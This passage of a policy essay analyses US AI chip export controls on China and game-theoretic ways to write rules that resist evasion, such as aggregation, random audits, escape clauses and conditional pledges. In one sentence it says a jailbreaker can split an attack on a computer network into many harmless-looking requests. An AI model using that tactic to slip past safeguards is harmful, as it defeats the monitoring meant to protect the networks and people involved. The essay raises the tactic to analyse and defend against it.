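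Under its January rule, BIS (2026) reviews applications for such licences case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X's TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit. The government seems to have chosen the limit to fit chips that companies were already selling, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the government's limit.

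The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, proof that American customers have enough supply, and checks on who will use the chips, including remote users. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, which would have as much total processing performance (TPP) as 6.7 million H20s.

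The approval also made the message to smugglers less clear. The Wire China notes that on the day Trump announced it, the Justice Department said it had broken up a ring accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China, many of them H200s. The government can consistently prosecute unlicensed sales while licensing others, but a Chinese buyer who had waited for Washington to relent would have felt vindicated.

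### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until last month, a Chinese company that could not buy an H200 could often rent one in Malaysia. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, the law firm Wiley says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Companies built large businesses on that decision. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to serve Chinese technology firms, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

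The new rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The table converts this limit into a number of chips by dividing 12,000,000 by each chip's TPP and rounding down.

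| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 5,067 |
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 333 |

A data centre can therefore rent at most 757 H200s to Chinese companies, for a total of 11,984,824 TPP. If a server with eight such chips costs $400,000, the limit is about 95 servers, worth $38 million. Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers, about 120 times as much. The limit allows enough chips for a university group or a small company, but too few to train a leading model.

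BIS also foresaw that operators might split a large cluster into small ones, so it adds together the TPP of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 500 H200s to Chinese customers at each of two sites. Each site provides 7,916,000 TPP, which is within the limit. If the sites are linked, their total of 15,832,000 exceeds the limit and the supplier needs a licence.

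The limit applies to data centres, though, not to customers. A Chinese firm could apparently rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators without putting any operator over the limit. It would struggle to train one large model that way, since connecting the sites might make them linked data centres. It could more easily use the chips to run finished models for its customers.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". As in Myerson's example of two meetings, this threat depends on the two sides dealing with each other again. The US government can't easily take back chips that operators already have, but an operator that wants the next generation has a lot more to lose than one that plans to leave the business or switch to Chinese chips.

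The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips will end up elsewhere. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts companies headquartered in the US if they file monthly reports, and also exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media. The second exemption fits BIS's stated purpose in the rule, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), of undermining the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models.

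One large gap is that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

### Stockpiling

Buyers who expect export controls can stock up before they take effect. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery the next year, because they feared new controls. Washington issued those controls in October and applied them to Nvidia's main chips immediately instead of after the planned 30 days. Much of the order was still undelivered when they took effect. Early in 2025, Chinese firms reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s within three months, shortly before the ban.

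China has also stockpiled parts. According to Epoch AI, stores of foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, help keep Huawei's production going.

Public rules always give some warning, and the long debates before American rules give more. The November 2026 rule gave almost no warning for new shipments. BIS released it on 16 November and put it into effect three days later, with a short extension only for shipments already on their way. The short notice made stockpiling harder, but it also gave honest companies very little time to adjust.

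### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because smugglers hide their shipments. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 total between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so several weaker chips may make up one.) The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations already account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the low end of the range could be right only if nearly every smuggled chip had come to light. That seems unlikely, and the true figure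 is probably well above the low end.

Nanos and colleagues measure by electrical power instead, and say SemiAnalysis's data shows that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If an H100 and its share of the server and network draw about 1.4 kilowatts, that is about 1.1 million chips. Newer chips draw more power, which would lower the count, but each also does more work. The 1.5-gigawatt figure rests mostly on private sources, so outsiders can't check it.

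Nanos and colleagues also offer public evidence from trade statistics. China records 75 times more value in servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. This alone proves little, because China records where a product was made while Taiwan records only its first destination, and many of the servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. The researchers find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips.

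The known criminal cases are small by comparison. Quartz reports that Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. Adding the American ring brings the total to $550 million, about a twentieth of the trade that Nanos and colleagues found for 2026 alone. Penalties can be severe, but smugglers seem to have had a low chance of incurring one.

Nvidia long said there was no evidence of diversion. According to PC Gamer, the *Financial Times* reported that about $1 billion of restricted chips had reached China in three months of 2025, but found no evidence that Nvidia knew or was involved. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, has contradicted the company's denials, and Nvidia now seems to argue mainly about scale. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes the company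 calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". Even if smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power, they might still be a small share of Nvidia's worldwide sales.

The supply routes have stayed open through several rounds of tighter export rules. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted chips were still reaching China through purchases by universities and shipments via Southeast Asia.

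### Renting abroad

Chinese firms rented more chips abroad because it was legal. SemiAnalysis wrote in early 2025 that firms such as ByteDance had unrestricted access to chips outside China through cloud companies. It was tracking about three gigawatts of new data centres in Malaysia alone, as much capacity as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to Malaysia, so the decision not to enforce it left this route open for another 18 months.

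Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If that is right, the published US limits on direct sales covered only slightly more than half of that computing power.

Companies reacted to the November rule well before the February deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's findings, values the cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. It adds that Chinese laboratories may train their models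 at home and run them abroad.

A delayed deal can resume, so these figures don't yet show how much computing power China will lose. But they do show that American firms and their bankers believed BIS would enforce the rule. If they're wrong, they lose some business, but they could lose access to the industry's most important chips by wrongly assuming that BIS won't enforce it.

### What China makes itself

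China's own chips are its most important outside option in the long run, but they remain a poor one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its chips would also trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030.

SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about processor production, calculating that China's leading chip factory could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if it made nothing else. The two assessments are compatible, because a processor is of little use for AI without fast memory. Memory holds Huawei back for now, so American controls on it may matter as much as the better-known limits on finished chips.

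According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. IFP estimates that the January rule might permit up to a third of that number.

### China's counter-moves

Beijing has responded with commitments of its own, most effectively over rare earths. These metals go into strong magnets for motors, weapons and many other products, and China dominates their processing. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. China can't have been responding to the H20 ban, which came later that month, but the licences gave Beijing something to offer in the talks before the H20's return.

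The United States and China made a clearer exchange that autumn. At the end of September, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by those companies. On 9 October, China announced much broader rare-earth controls, some of which would apply to products made outside China. Three weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to suspend their new measures for a year.

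China has also limited its own companies' purchases. After the H20 became available again in 2025, regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and urged companies to avoid the chip, particularly for government work. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had instructions not to let H200s in. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand. By then, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million.

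China's limits on buying American chips weaken any American threat to withhold them, because a country that refuses to buy chips loses little when another refuses to sell them. The limits also guarantee customers for Huawei, but they hurt China because Huawei can't meet the demand. Beijing's approval of some H200s suggests that it found a full refusal too harmful, and the banned chips reportedly found in a state-owned company's network suggest that China still wants them. Washington has good reason to doubt that China could do without American chips for long.

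In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

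This gives Beijing less leverage than rare earths do, since the Chinese models that American companies have adopted are mostly ones that anyone can download. It could matter more when combined with the American rule. If Chinese laboratories train at home and run their models abroad, they will have to satisfy BIS about the chips and Beijing about the models. A draft is also easy to soften, so China can offer changes in later talks without appearing to retreat.

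### How much computing power the rules withhold

The physical effect depends heavily on which rule applies and whether anyone enforces it. IFP estimated that in 2026 the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China if it banned all chip exports and stopped all smuggling. If it let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newest chip at the time, the ratio would fall below 4. If every American chipmaker sold China comparable products, China could come out slightly ahead. The B30A is too powerful to be sold under the limit Washington set in January. But given the scale of smuggling that Epoch AI describes, the ratio of 31 was never realistic.

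Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares two policies. Under the first, Washington makes deals and lets Chinese firms rent chips from large American cloud companies. Under the second, it enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how much larger the American stock of computing power would be in 2030 than the total available to Chinese firms.

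| | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| **Deal-making** | 5 times | 3 times |
| **Strict enforcement** | 17 times | 5 times |

The main argument for selling, made by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others, is that controls push China towards self-reliance, while sales keep it dependent. On these figures, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy even if strict enforcement guaranteed a strong Chinese chip industry and deal-making guaranteed a weak one. In every other case, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead.

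Huang's argument could be right about the years after 2030, when a strong Chinese industry would matter more. The estimates also leave out the revenue that American firms would lose and any Chinese retaliation. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely, partly because Washington fears that retaliation. On computing power alone, the case for strict enforcement this decade is strong, provided that the government can stop smuggling and renting. If it can't, the United States would lose the legal sales without gaining the larger lead.

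### Whether Beijing learned that pressure works

On one reading of this record, the reversals taught Beijing that it can buy off American controls with counter-pressure. A small example shows how quickly that lesson could take hold. Suppose that restricting rare earths costs Beijing 4 and that an American concession is worth 10 to it, so pressure pays if the chance of a concession is above 40%. Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington is soft and gives way 80% of the time. Otherwise, Washington is firm and gives way only 20% of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

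At first, the chance of a concession is 32% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), so Beijing does nothing. If Washington then makes one concession for some other reason, Beijing should raise its estimate that Washington is soft from 20% to 50%. The chance of a further concession rises to 50%, and pressure becomes worthwhile. If Washington withstands that pressure, the estimate falls back to 20% and pressure is no longer worthwhile.

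The autumn 2025 truce fits this reading best, because BIS suspended a rule three weeks after China retaliated. The H20 case fits it partly. Washington regained access to Chinese magnets, but it had been able to buy them freely until April 2025, so its concession only restored what it had before.

The H200 decision hardly looks like a concession to pressure from Beijing. The 25% comes out of Nvidia's sales, not from Beijing, and China is not publicly known to have given anything in return. Beijing also turned away many of the chips, which would be odd if it had pressed for them. TechSpot reports that Huang had lobbied Trump to allow direct sales and keep the controls loose. Like the third party in Schelling's house sale, Nvidia was a weak point in the commitment. It stood to earn billions if the government gave way, so Beijing didn't have to apply any pressure itself.

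On the other reading, flexibility let Washington offer to relax its rules in exchange for magnets, which were worth having. But for such a trade to work, the other side has to believe that the restriction will stay off after it makes its own concession. Washington's record makes that hard to believe too, since it allowed the H20, banned it and allowed it again within two years.

Suppose China is considering a memory factory that costs 10. It will be worth 15 if American controls are tight over its lifetime and 3 if Chinese firms can freely buy Nvidia's chips. Building it pays if the chance of tight controls is above 58% (7/12). If China puts that chance at 60%, it will build the factory even in a year when the United States is selling chips. An American offer to sell chips can then do very little to discourage construction, because China expects the offer to expire. Frequent policy changes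 thus weaken both the threat to withhold chips and the promise to supply them.

Washington has also seldom stated what China could do to get the controls lifted. The controls' declared purpose is to deny China computing power for military and other sensitive uses, and a government pursuing that aim would keep them whatever China did. This is a sound reason for a control, but it means most of the rules were never conditional threats. Officials such as Bessent later turned them into bargaining tools. I think that is the most damaging part of the record, because it gives Beijing reason to treat every later control as an opening bid, including those Washington considers essential.

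The November rule could change this impression or confirm it. It came out days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. A government that wanted to avoid offence would have waited, but a new restriction would also be most useful then as something to trade away. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this showed the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end".

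The rule looks stronger because powerful officials wanted it enough to overrule the agency in charge. But the same agency will now decide on the licences, and the officials who overruled it may not always prevail, which makes the rule look weaker. The rule also followed a scandal over ties between Nvidia's leadership and Megaspeed, and Beijing may expect support for the rule to fade as the scandal leaves the news. Huang resigned but has already returned to his post.

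Congress could make the rule harder to reverse by putting it into law, and Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation. Until then, BIS's licensing decisions will be the best evidence of the rule's credibility. If BIS grants most of the applications it receives by 17 February, Chinese firms will be able to keep renting much of what they rent today, and Beijing will have another example of a US reversal.

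## Finding the gaps in a rule and writing a better one

Even if BIS never reverses its November rule, buyers may get round it. Many published rules fail this way. The author keeps its word, but the other side obeys the text and still gets most of what it wanted. Reading a rule as an adversary would helps to find these gaps and judge how hard each would be to exploit.

### Five ways round a published rule

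An adversary can stay just under a rule's threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20. This is compliance if the threshold measures everything the rule's author cares about, but a loophole if it misses something that matters, such as the H20's fast memory.

An adversary can also advance in steps too small to trigger a response. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have defeated his rivals by getting them to cut off ever-larger parts of their own parties, like slices of salami. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling credits the tactic to children. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. If each step does the defender 1 unit of harm and responding does 5, no single step justifies a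 response, but ten steps do 10 units of harm. A jailbreaker can do the same by dividing an attack on a computer network into many requests that each look harmless.

Schelling adds that people often test a commitment in a way they can disown. If anyone objects, they say the trespass was an accident, and if nobody does, they treat it as a precedent.

A simpler tactic is to act before the rule takes effect, as Chinese firms did when they ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips ahead of the 2023 controls.

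If a rule has an escape clause, an adversary can try to bring about its conditions. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a careless release by a competitor could lead OpenAI to loosen its own safeguards. The rule's author may also exploit the clause, since the author usually decides whether the conditions hold.

Finally, the other side can make a deal with a competitor that made no such promise, as the Pentagon did with OpenAI within hours of Anthropic's refusal. A company can't close this gap by rewording its own policy.

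### A limit that a buyer can split

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a buyer wants 100 units of computing power and gains 1 from each unit after paying for it. Suppliers need a licence to install more than 40 units for the buyer at any one site, and the government refuses every application. Each site after the first costs the buyer extra for land, power and staff. The buyer can have 40 units at one site, 80 at two, or 100 at three. The table shows its gain from each choice, with the best in bold.

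| Cost of each extra site | One site | Two sites | Three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 70 | **80** |
| 30 | 40 | **50** | 40 |
| 50 | **40** | 30 | 0 |

The third site adds 20 units, so it is not worthwhile if an extra site costs more than 20. The second adds 40, so splitting is not worthwhile at all if an extra site costs more than 40.

Halving the limit to 20 units would not stop this buyer if sites cost only 10 each. It would use five sites, still get all 100 units and gain 60. The lower limit would also affect many small users who never intended to split anything.

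If the government keeps the limit at 40 but adds up all the sites that serve the same buyer, the buyer's gain falls from 80 to 40, because extra sites, at 10 each, no longer bring it more computing power. The buyer could still set up front companies that pose as separate buyers. If a front costs 10 to run and has a 20% chance of discovery, with a fine of 50, each extra site costs an expected 30 in total. The buyer would set up one front, get 80 units and gain 50. To make that front unprofitable, the government would have to raise the chance of discovery above 40%.

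Aggregation therefore depends on how well the government can trace ownership, which is harder than counting chips in a building. The American remote-access rule avoids some of this work by aggregating only linked data centres, but a customer can still rent from several unconnected operators.

Making licences easier to get would also reduce splitting. Suppose the government didn't aggregate sites but granted every licence, and the delay and paperwork cost the buyer 30. The buyer would gain 70 by applying, so it would split its purchase only if each extra site cost less than 15. Easier licensing helps when the government mainly wants to know who has the computing power, but not when it wants to withhold it.

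### Broad standards instead of sharp lines

The government could replace the 40-unit limit with a broad standard, such as a ban on supplying more computing power than a buyer needs for civilian work. Nobody could design a purchase to fall just under that standard.

*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. Rule-makers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a standard gets its detailed content afterwards, when someone applies it to a case. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply. Suppose a rule costs 500 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 100 to write and 5 per case. The rule is cheaper over more than 100 cases. A standard therefore makes more sense for rare and varied events, such as a new kind of dangerous capability, than for millions of chip sales.

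People are also more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires. But a rule may forbid harmless acts and allow harmful ones, a concern Kaplow also examines.

A standard is also harder to make credible as a commitment, because its author can always say that a particular act didn't quite violate it, and will be tempted to say so when enforcement would hurt. Schelling observes that every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't operate, and that this threshold is usually unclear. A vague standard makes it even less clear, which encourages people to test it.

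One compromise is to keep the numerical limit and add a standard that forbids arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid it. Ordinary buyers can then rely on the limit, and only those who structure their purchases around it have to worry about how an official will judge them.

### Checks that nobody can predict

Random checks are especially useful against salami tactics. Schelling suggests that a country that can't respond to every small violation might benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting, and compares this to "an occasional booby trap placed at random". Suppose a company closely examines 5% of a user's requests. If a task takes 20 forbidden requests, the company has a 64% chance of examining at least one. If each request is worth 1 to the user, a penalty above 20 makes even one forbidden request unprofitable.

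A company can announce that it checks a random 5% of requests. It only needs to hide the details of its method, such as which requests it checks. If it hid the existence of the checks, they would deter nobody, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had stopped doing them.

Random checks also fall on innocent people. If a company makes ten million checks and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will flag 10,000 legitimate requests. Responding harshly to a few small violations while ignoring similar ones will also look unfair, and a regulator may have to defend this selective enforcement in court.

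### Rules that tighten automatically

A limit can become obsolete while its wording stays the same. Suppose better software halves the computing power required for some dangerous capability every year. If that capability takes 160 units today, a limit of 40 keeps it out of reach for only two years. The author could write the rule so that the limit also halves every year, to 20 after one year and 10 after two. Nobody would have to win a new argument each year against companies that wanted a delay.

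If a limit falls on a published schedule, buyers can stock up before each cut. The limit will also affect more and more ordinary users, and it will keep falling even if software stops improving. Because the cuts are automatic, the political fight will shift to whether to suspend them.

A rule can instead tighten in response to what the other side does. Schelling describes how French forces occupied part of northern Italy in 1945 and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told the French that their army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. This worked because the army depended on those supplies. The pressure grew with time, without Truman having to attack or take any other dramatic step.

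A regulator could similarly charge a company a small fee that doubled every month until the company published a promised safety report. The fee would be a more credible threat than closing the company. Like Truman's measure, it would only work if the company couldn't easily do without something the regulator controls.

### When a simple minimum is best

Whoever writes a rule must also decide how much freedom to leave those who apply it. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who sets a savings rule for their own future. The person expects to be tempted to overspend, but may also have a good reason to spend that nobody else can verify. The paper applies the same model to caps on government spending. The model also fits a company whose leaders set a minimum safety budget for managers who will later be in a hurry.

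Suppose the managers will divide a budget of 100 between product work, c, and safety work, k. The leaders want them to maximise

θ ln c + ln k

where θ is how urgent the product work turns out to be. When the time comes, the managers will instead maximise

θ ln c + β ln k

where β is less than 1 because they are tempted to neglect safety. (The model allows for many other functions, but logarithms make the sums easy.) Only the managers can observe θ. Let β be 0.8, and let θ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The best rule is then a minimum safety budget of 44.4.

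| Urgency of product work (θ) | Safety budget the leaders want | What managers choose if free | What they choose under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| 1.0 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 1.5 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 44.4 |

The minimum of 44.4 changes what managers do only when θ is above 1, which happens half the time. In those cases θ averages 1.25, and 44.4 is what the leaders would want at that value. The minimum is too strict in the most urgent cases, where even the leaders would have accepted 40. If temptation were stronger, with β at 0.6, the best minimum would rise to 48.3 and constrain managers about 86% of the time.

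Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a minimum. When θ is above 1.2 in this example, managers want a smaller safety budget than the leaders would choose at any possible level of urgency, so there is no reason to give managers discretion over such choices.

A minimum on its own is the best rule if, over the range where managers remain free to choose, greater urgency doesn't become rarer too quickly. If f(θ) is how common each level of urgency is, and f′(θ) its slope, the condition is

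θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β).

When β is 0.8, the right-hand side is −6, so a level of urgency that is 1% higher can be at most about 6% less common. Most ordinary distributions meet this condition when temptation is mild. If the condition fails, the leaders can do better by also forbidding some range of safety budgets above the minimum. Managers who would have chosen a budget in that range must then move to one end of it, and more of them move to the safer end.

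The model assumes that the minimum will hold. If a company can lower it whenever product work becomes urgent, its managers are as free to choose as they would be without a minimum. The model also leaves out fines and rewards, and assumes that nobody can check the managers' reasons.

### Letting someone else decide on exceptions

*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) drops that last assumption. In its model, the rule-maker can pay for an audit that reveals whether a request for an exception is justified. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an audited escape clause. People may do as they like up to the threshold, and anyone who wants to go far enough beyond it must be audited. In the safety example, managers facing the most urgent product work could prove it and get permission to spend only 40 on safety.

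Audits also help the author deal with people who never request one. Since nobody can claim an exceptional need without proving it, the author can set a stricter threshold for everyone else. Auditing everybody is never the best policy, however few resources the audits take.

If audits cost more, the author may do better by auditing only mid-sized requests and letting the largest through unaudited. But this requires the author to stick to decisions that look wasteful once the audit is over. Halac and Yared find that an author who can't commit to that should use the ordinary threshold with an escape clause whenever audits are worth having. AI companies are probably in this position because they can revise their own policies.

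Germany's fiscal rule shows how the wording of such a clause can improve. Until 2010, the government could exceed its deficit limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a broad phrase. The newer clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and have a major effect on its finances. Parliament must approve each use, along with a plan to pay off the extra debt. The government can't qualify by causing an emergency itself, and the repayment plan makes a false claim less attractive.

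An AI company could require an outside body to approve exceptions to its policy, and allow them only on grounds that neither the company nor a competitor could create. But audits are imperfect, and auditors may depend on the company for access or fees. Audits also take time, which is a problem in urgent cases such as military operations.

### Promises that read each other

These repairs don't address competitors that made no promise. To address them, a company has to make its own restraint depend on what others do, as Anthropic tries to do with its competitor clauses.

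The purest version of this idea is program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. Each player hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other player's program, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. Suppose two developers can each take care or race, with payoffs like those in the first meeting of Myerson's example. Each gets 30 if both take care and 20 if both race. If only one races, it gets 50 and the other gets nothing. If they play once without such programs, both race.

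Now suppose each developer submits a program that takes care if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and races otherwise. Each gets 30. A developer that switches to any other program will face a rival that races, so it can get at most 20. Neither has a reason to switch, even though they play only once and no court enforces anything.

Requiring an exact copy is impractical, because one extra space in the code would start a race. A program called FairBot instead takes care if it can prove that the other program will take care when facing it. Two FairBots will both take care, rather than wait for each other forever. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. Each FairBot can therefore find the proof it needs.

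No general method can predict what every program will do. Lin and colleagues therefore had language models read the other player's code and write a response. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where players gather food together. Players in such games mostly want the same thing, so the results don't show whether a language model would notice code written to deceive it.

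A company's published policy is much less informative than source code, because managers can depart from it. A rival would have to inspect whatever actually controls the decision, such as the system that assigns chips to a training run, and would need evidence that the company had no chips elsewhere. Between states, inspectors would have as much trouble ruling out secret systems as they would with a foreclosure guarantee.

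Conditional promises written in ordinary language can also leave each side waiting for the other, a problem that FairBot avoids. If two companies each promise to delay once the other has delayed, neither ever has to delay. They could instead give signed promises to a third party that puts both into force at the same time.

### Making a failed bargain less harmful

Conditional promises can also reduce the damage when two sides fail to agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair. They make the same demands as before but arrange for a clash to do less harm.

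In one version, each side uses a renegotiation program, which makes that side's usual demand. If the demands clash and the other side has a similar program, both programs propose a less harmful outcome and accept it if their proposals match. In another version, one side adopts a surrogate goal, something it cares about only so that others will threaten that instead of what it really values. If someone carries out the threat, it does less damage.

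Suppose two states are dividing a gain of 100. Each demands 60, and the dispute starts a trade war that leaves each with 10. If they had agreed beforehand to send incompatible demands to an arbitrator who would give each 30, both would be better off, and nothing would change when their demands were compatible.

However, a milder clash can encourage higher demands. Suppose a state is sure to get 50 if it demands 50. If a clash would leave the state with 10, demanding 60 is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 80% likely to give way. If a clash would leave it with 30, that threshold falls to about 67%. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to accept such an arrangement only if taking part doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. How they could establish this is still an open question.

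The timing of commitments also matters, because two AI systems may lock in incompatible demands before either can verify the other's, like Schelling's bargainers who negotiate by letter. Promising to back down if the demands turn out to be incompatible may not help, because the other system could exploit the promise by demanding more. Surrogate goals arguably work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

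Companies could get some of the benefit from an ordinary contract. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have agreed in 2025 that failed talks would end in a planned handover to another supplier. Each side would have had to verify only that the other followed the plan, and a court could have helped. States usually have no court that can compel them, so each would need some assurance that the other wouldn't ignore the arbitrator, perhaps through assets held by a third party. A surrogate goal would be even harder to verify, because the side making the threat must believe the other will give way to protect something it only recently chose to care about.

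### Safety pledges with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) ask whether voluntary pledges could prevent a careless race if breaking one brought a penalty. In their model, two developers compete for a prize of 10,000 that takes about 100 rounds of safe work to reach. A careless developer saves a small cost each round and works faster, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

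Suppose careless work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Leaving aside the small sums developers earn and spend along the way, two safe developers share the prize and average 50 each per round. Two careless developers average 75 each if they avoid disaster. When a careless developer faces a safe one, the safe one gets nothing and the careless one averages 150 if it avoids disaster. With a 60% risk of disaster, two careless developers average only 30 each, but a careless one facing a safe one averages 60. Both would be better off if both were safe, yet each is tempted to be careless because it would average 60 instead of 50 against a safe rival.

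If s is the speed of careless work, this conflict arises when the risk of disaster lies between

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s),

or between 33% and 78% when s is 1.5. Above that range, developers tend to be safe without any pledge. Below it, the two developers together do best by taking the risk.

Before the race, each developer can offer to make a safety pledge, which binds them only if both agree. A developer that refuses faces no penalty for carelessness. If one breaks its pledge, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy those who do well, to see which strategies spread.

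When the risk is low, most players take the risk and refuse to pledge. In the lower part of the range of risks where conflict arises, the most successful players pledge, keep their word with others who pledge, punish those who cheat, and are careless towards anyone who refuses. At higher risks, most players work safely without pledging.

If the penalty applies to every developer who takes risks, rather than only to those who break a pledge, strong penalties suppress risk-taking even when both developers would gain from it. Pledges avoid this, and the regulator doesn't need to know in advance how risky the technology is. But the penalty has to be effective. Pledges work well when punishing a cheat slows the punisher by 0.3 and the cheat by 1, but when it slows each of them by 1, some developers make pledges and break them.

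The model's weakest assumption is that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If that were true, a 30% risk of disaster could be worth taking. If disasters also hurt the public, the range of risks worth taking would be much smaller, and a regulator would have good reason to restrain developers who refused to pledge. It would also be dangerous for careful developers to respond to a refusal by becoming careless, as the successful players in the model do.

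The model also assumes that others can always detect a broken pledge. To enforce pledges between companies, an inspector would need regular access to training and testing, and the power to slow down a company that cheats, perhaps by suspending its access to computing power. The 2023 White House commitments had no such inspector and no penalty. Penalties are especially hard to arrange between states, because a state that makes its own chips can keep racing whatever an institution decides.
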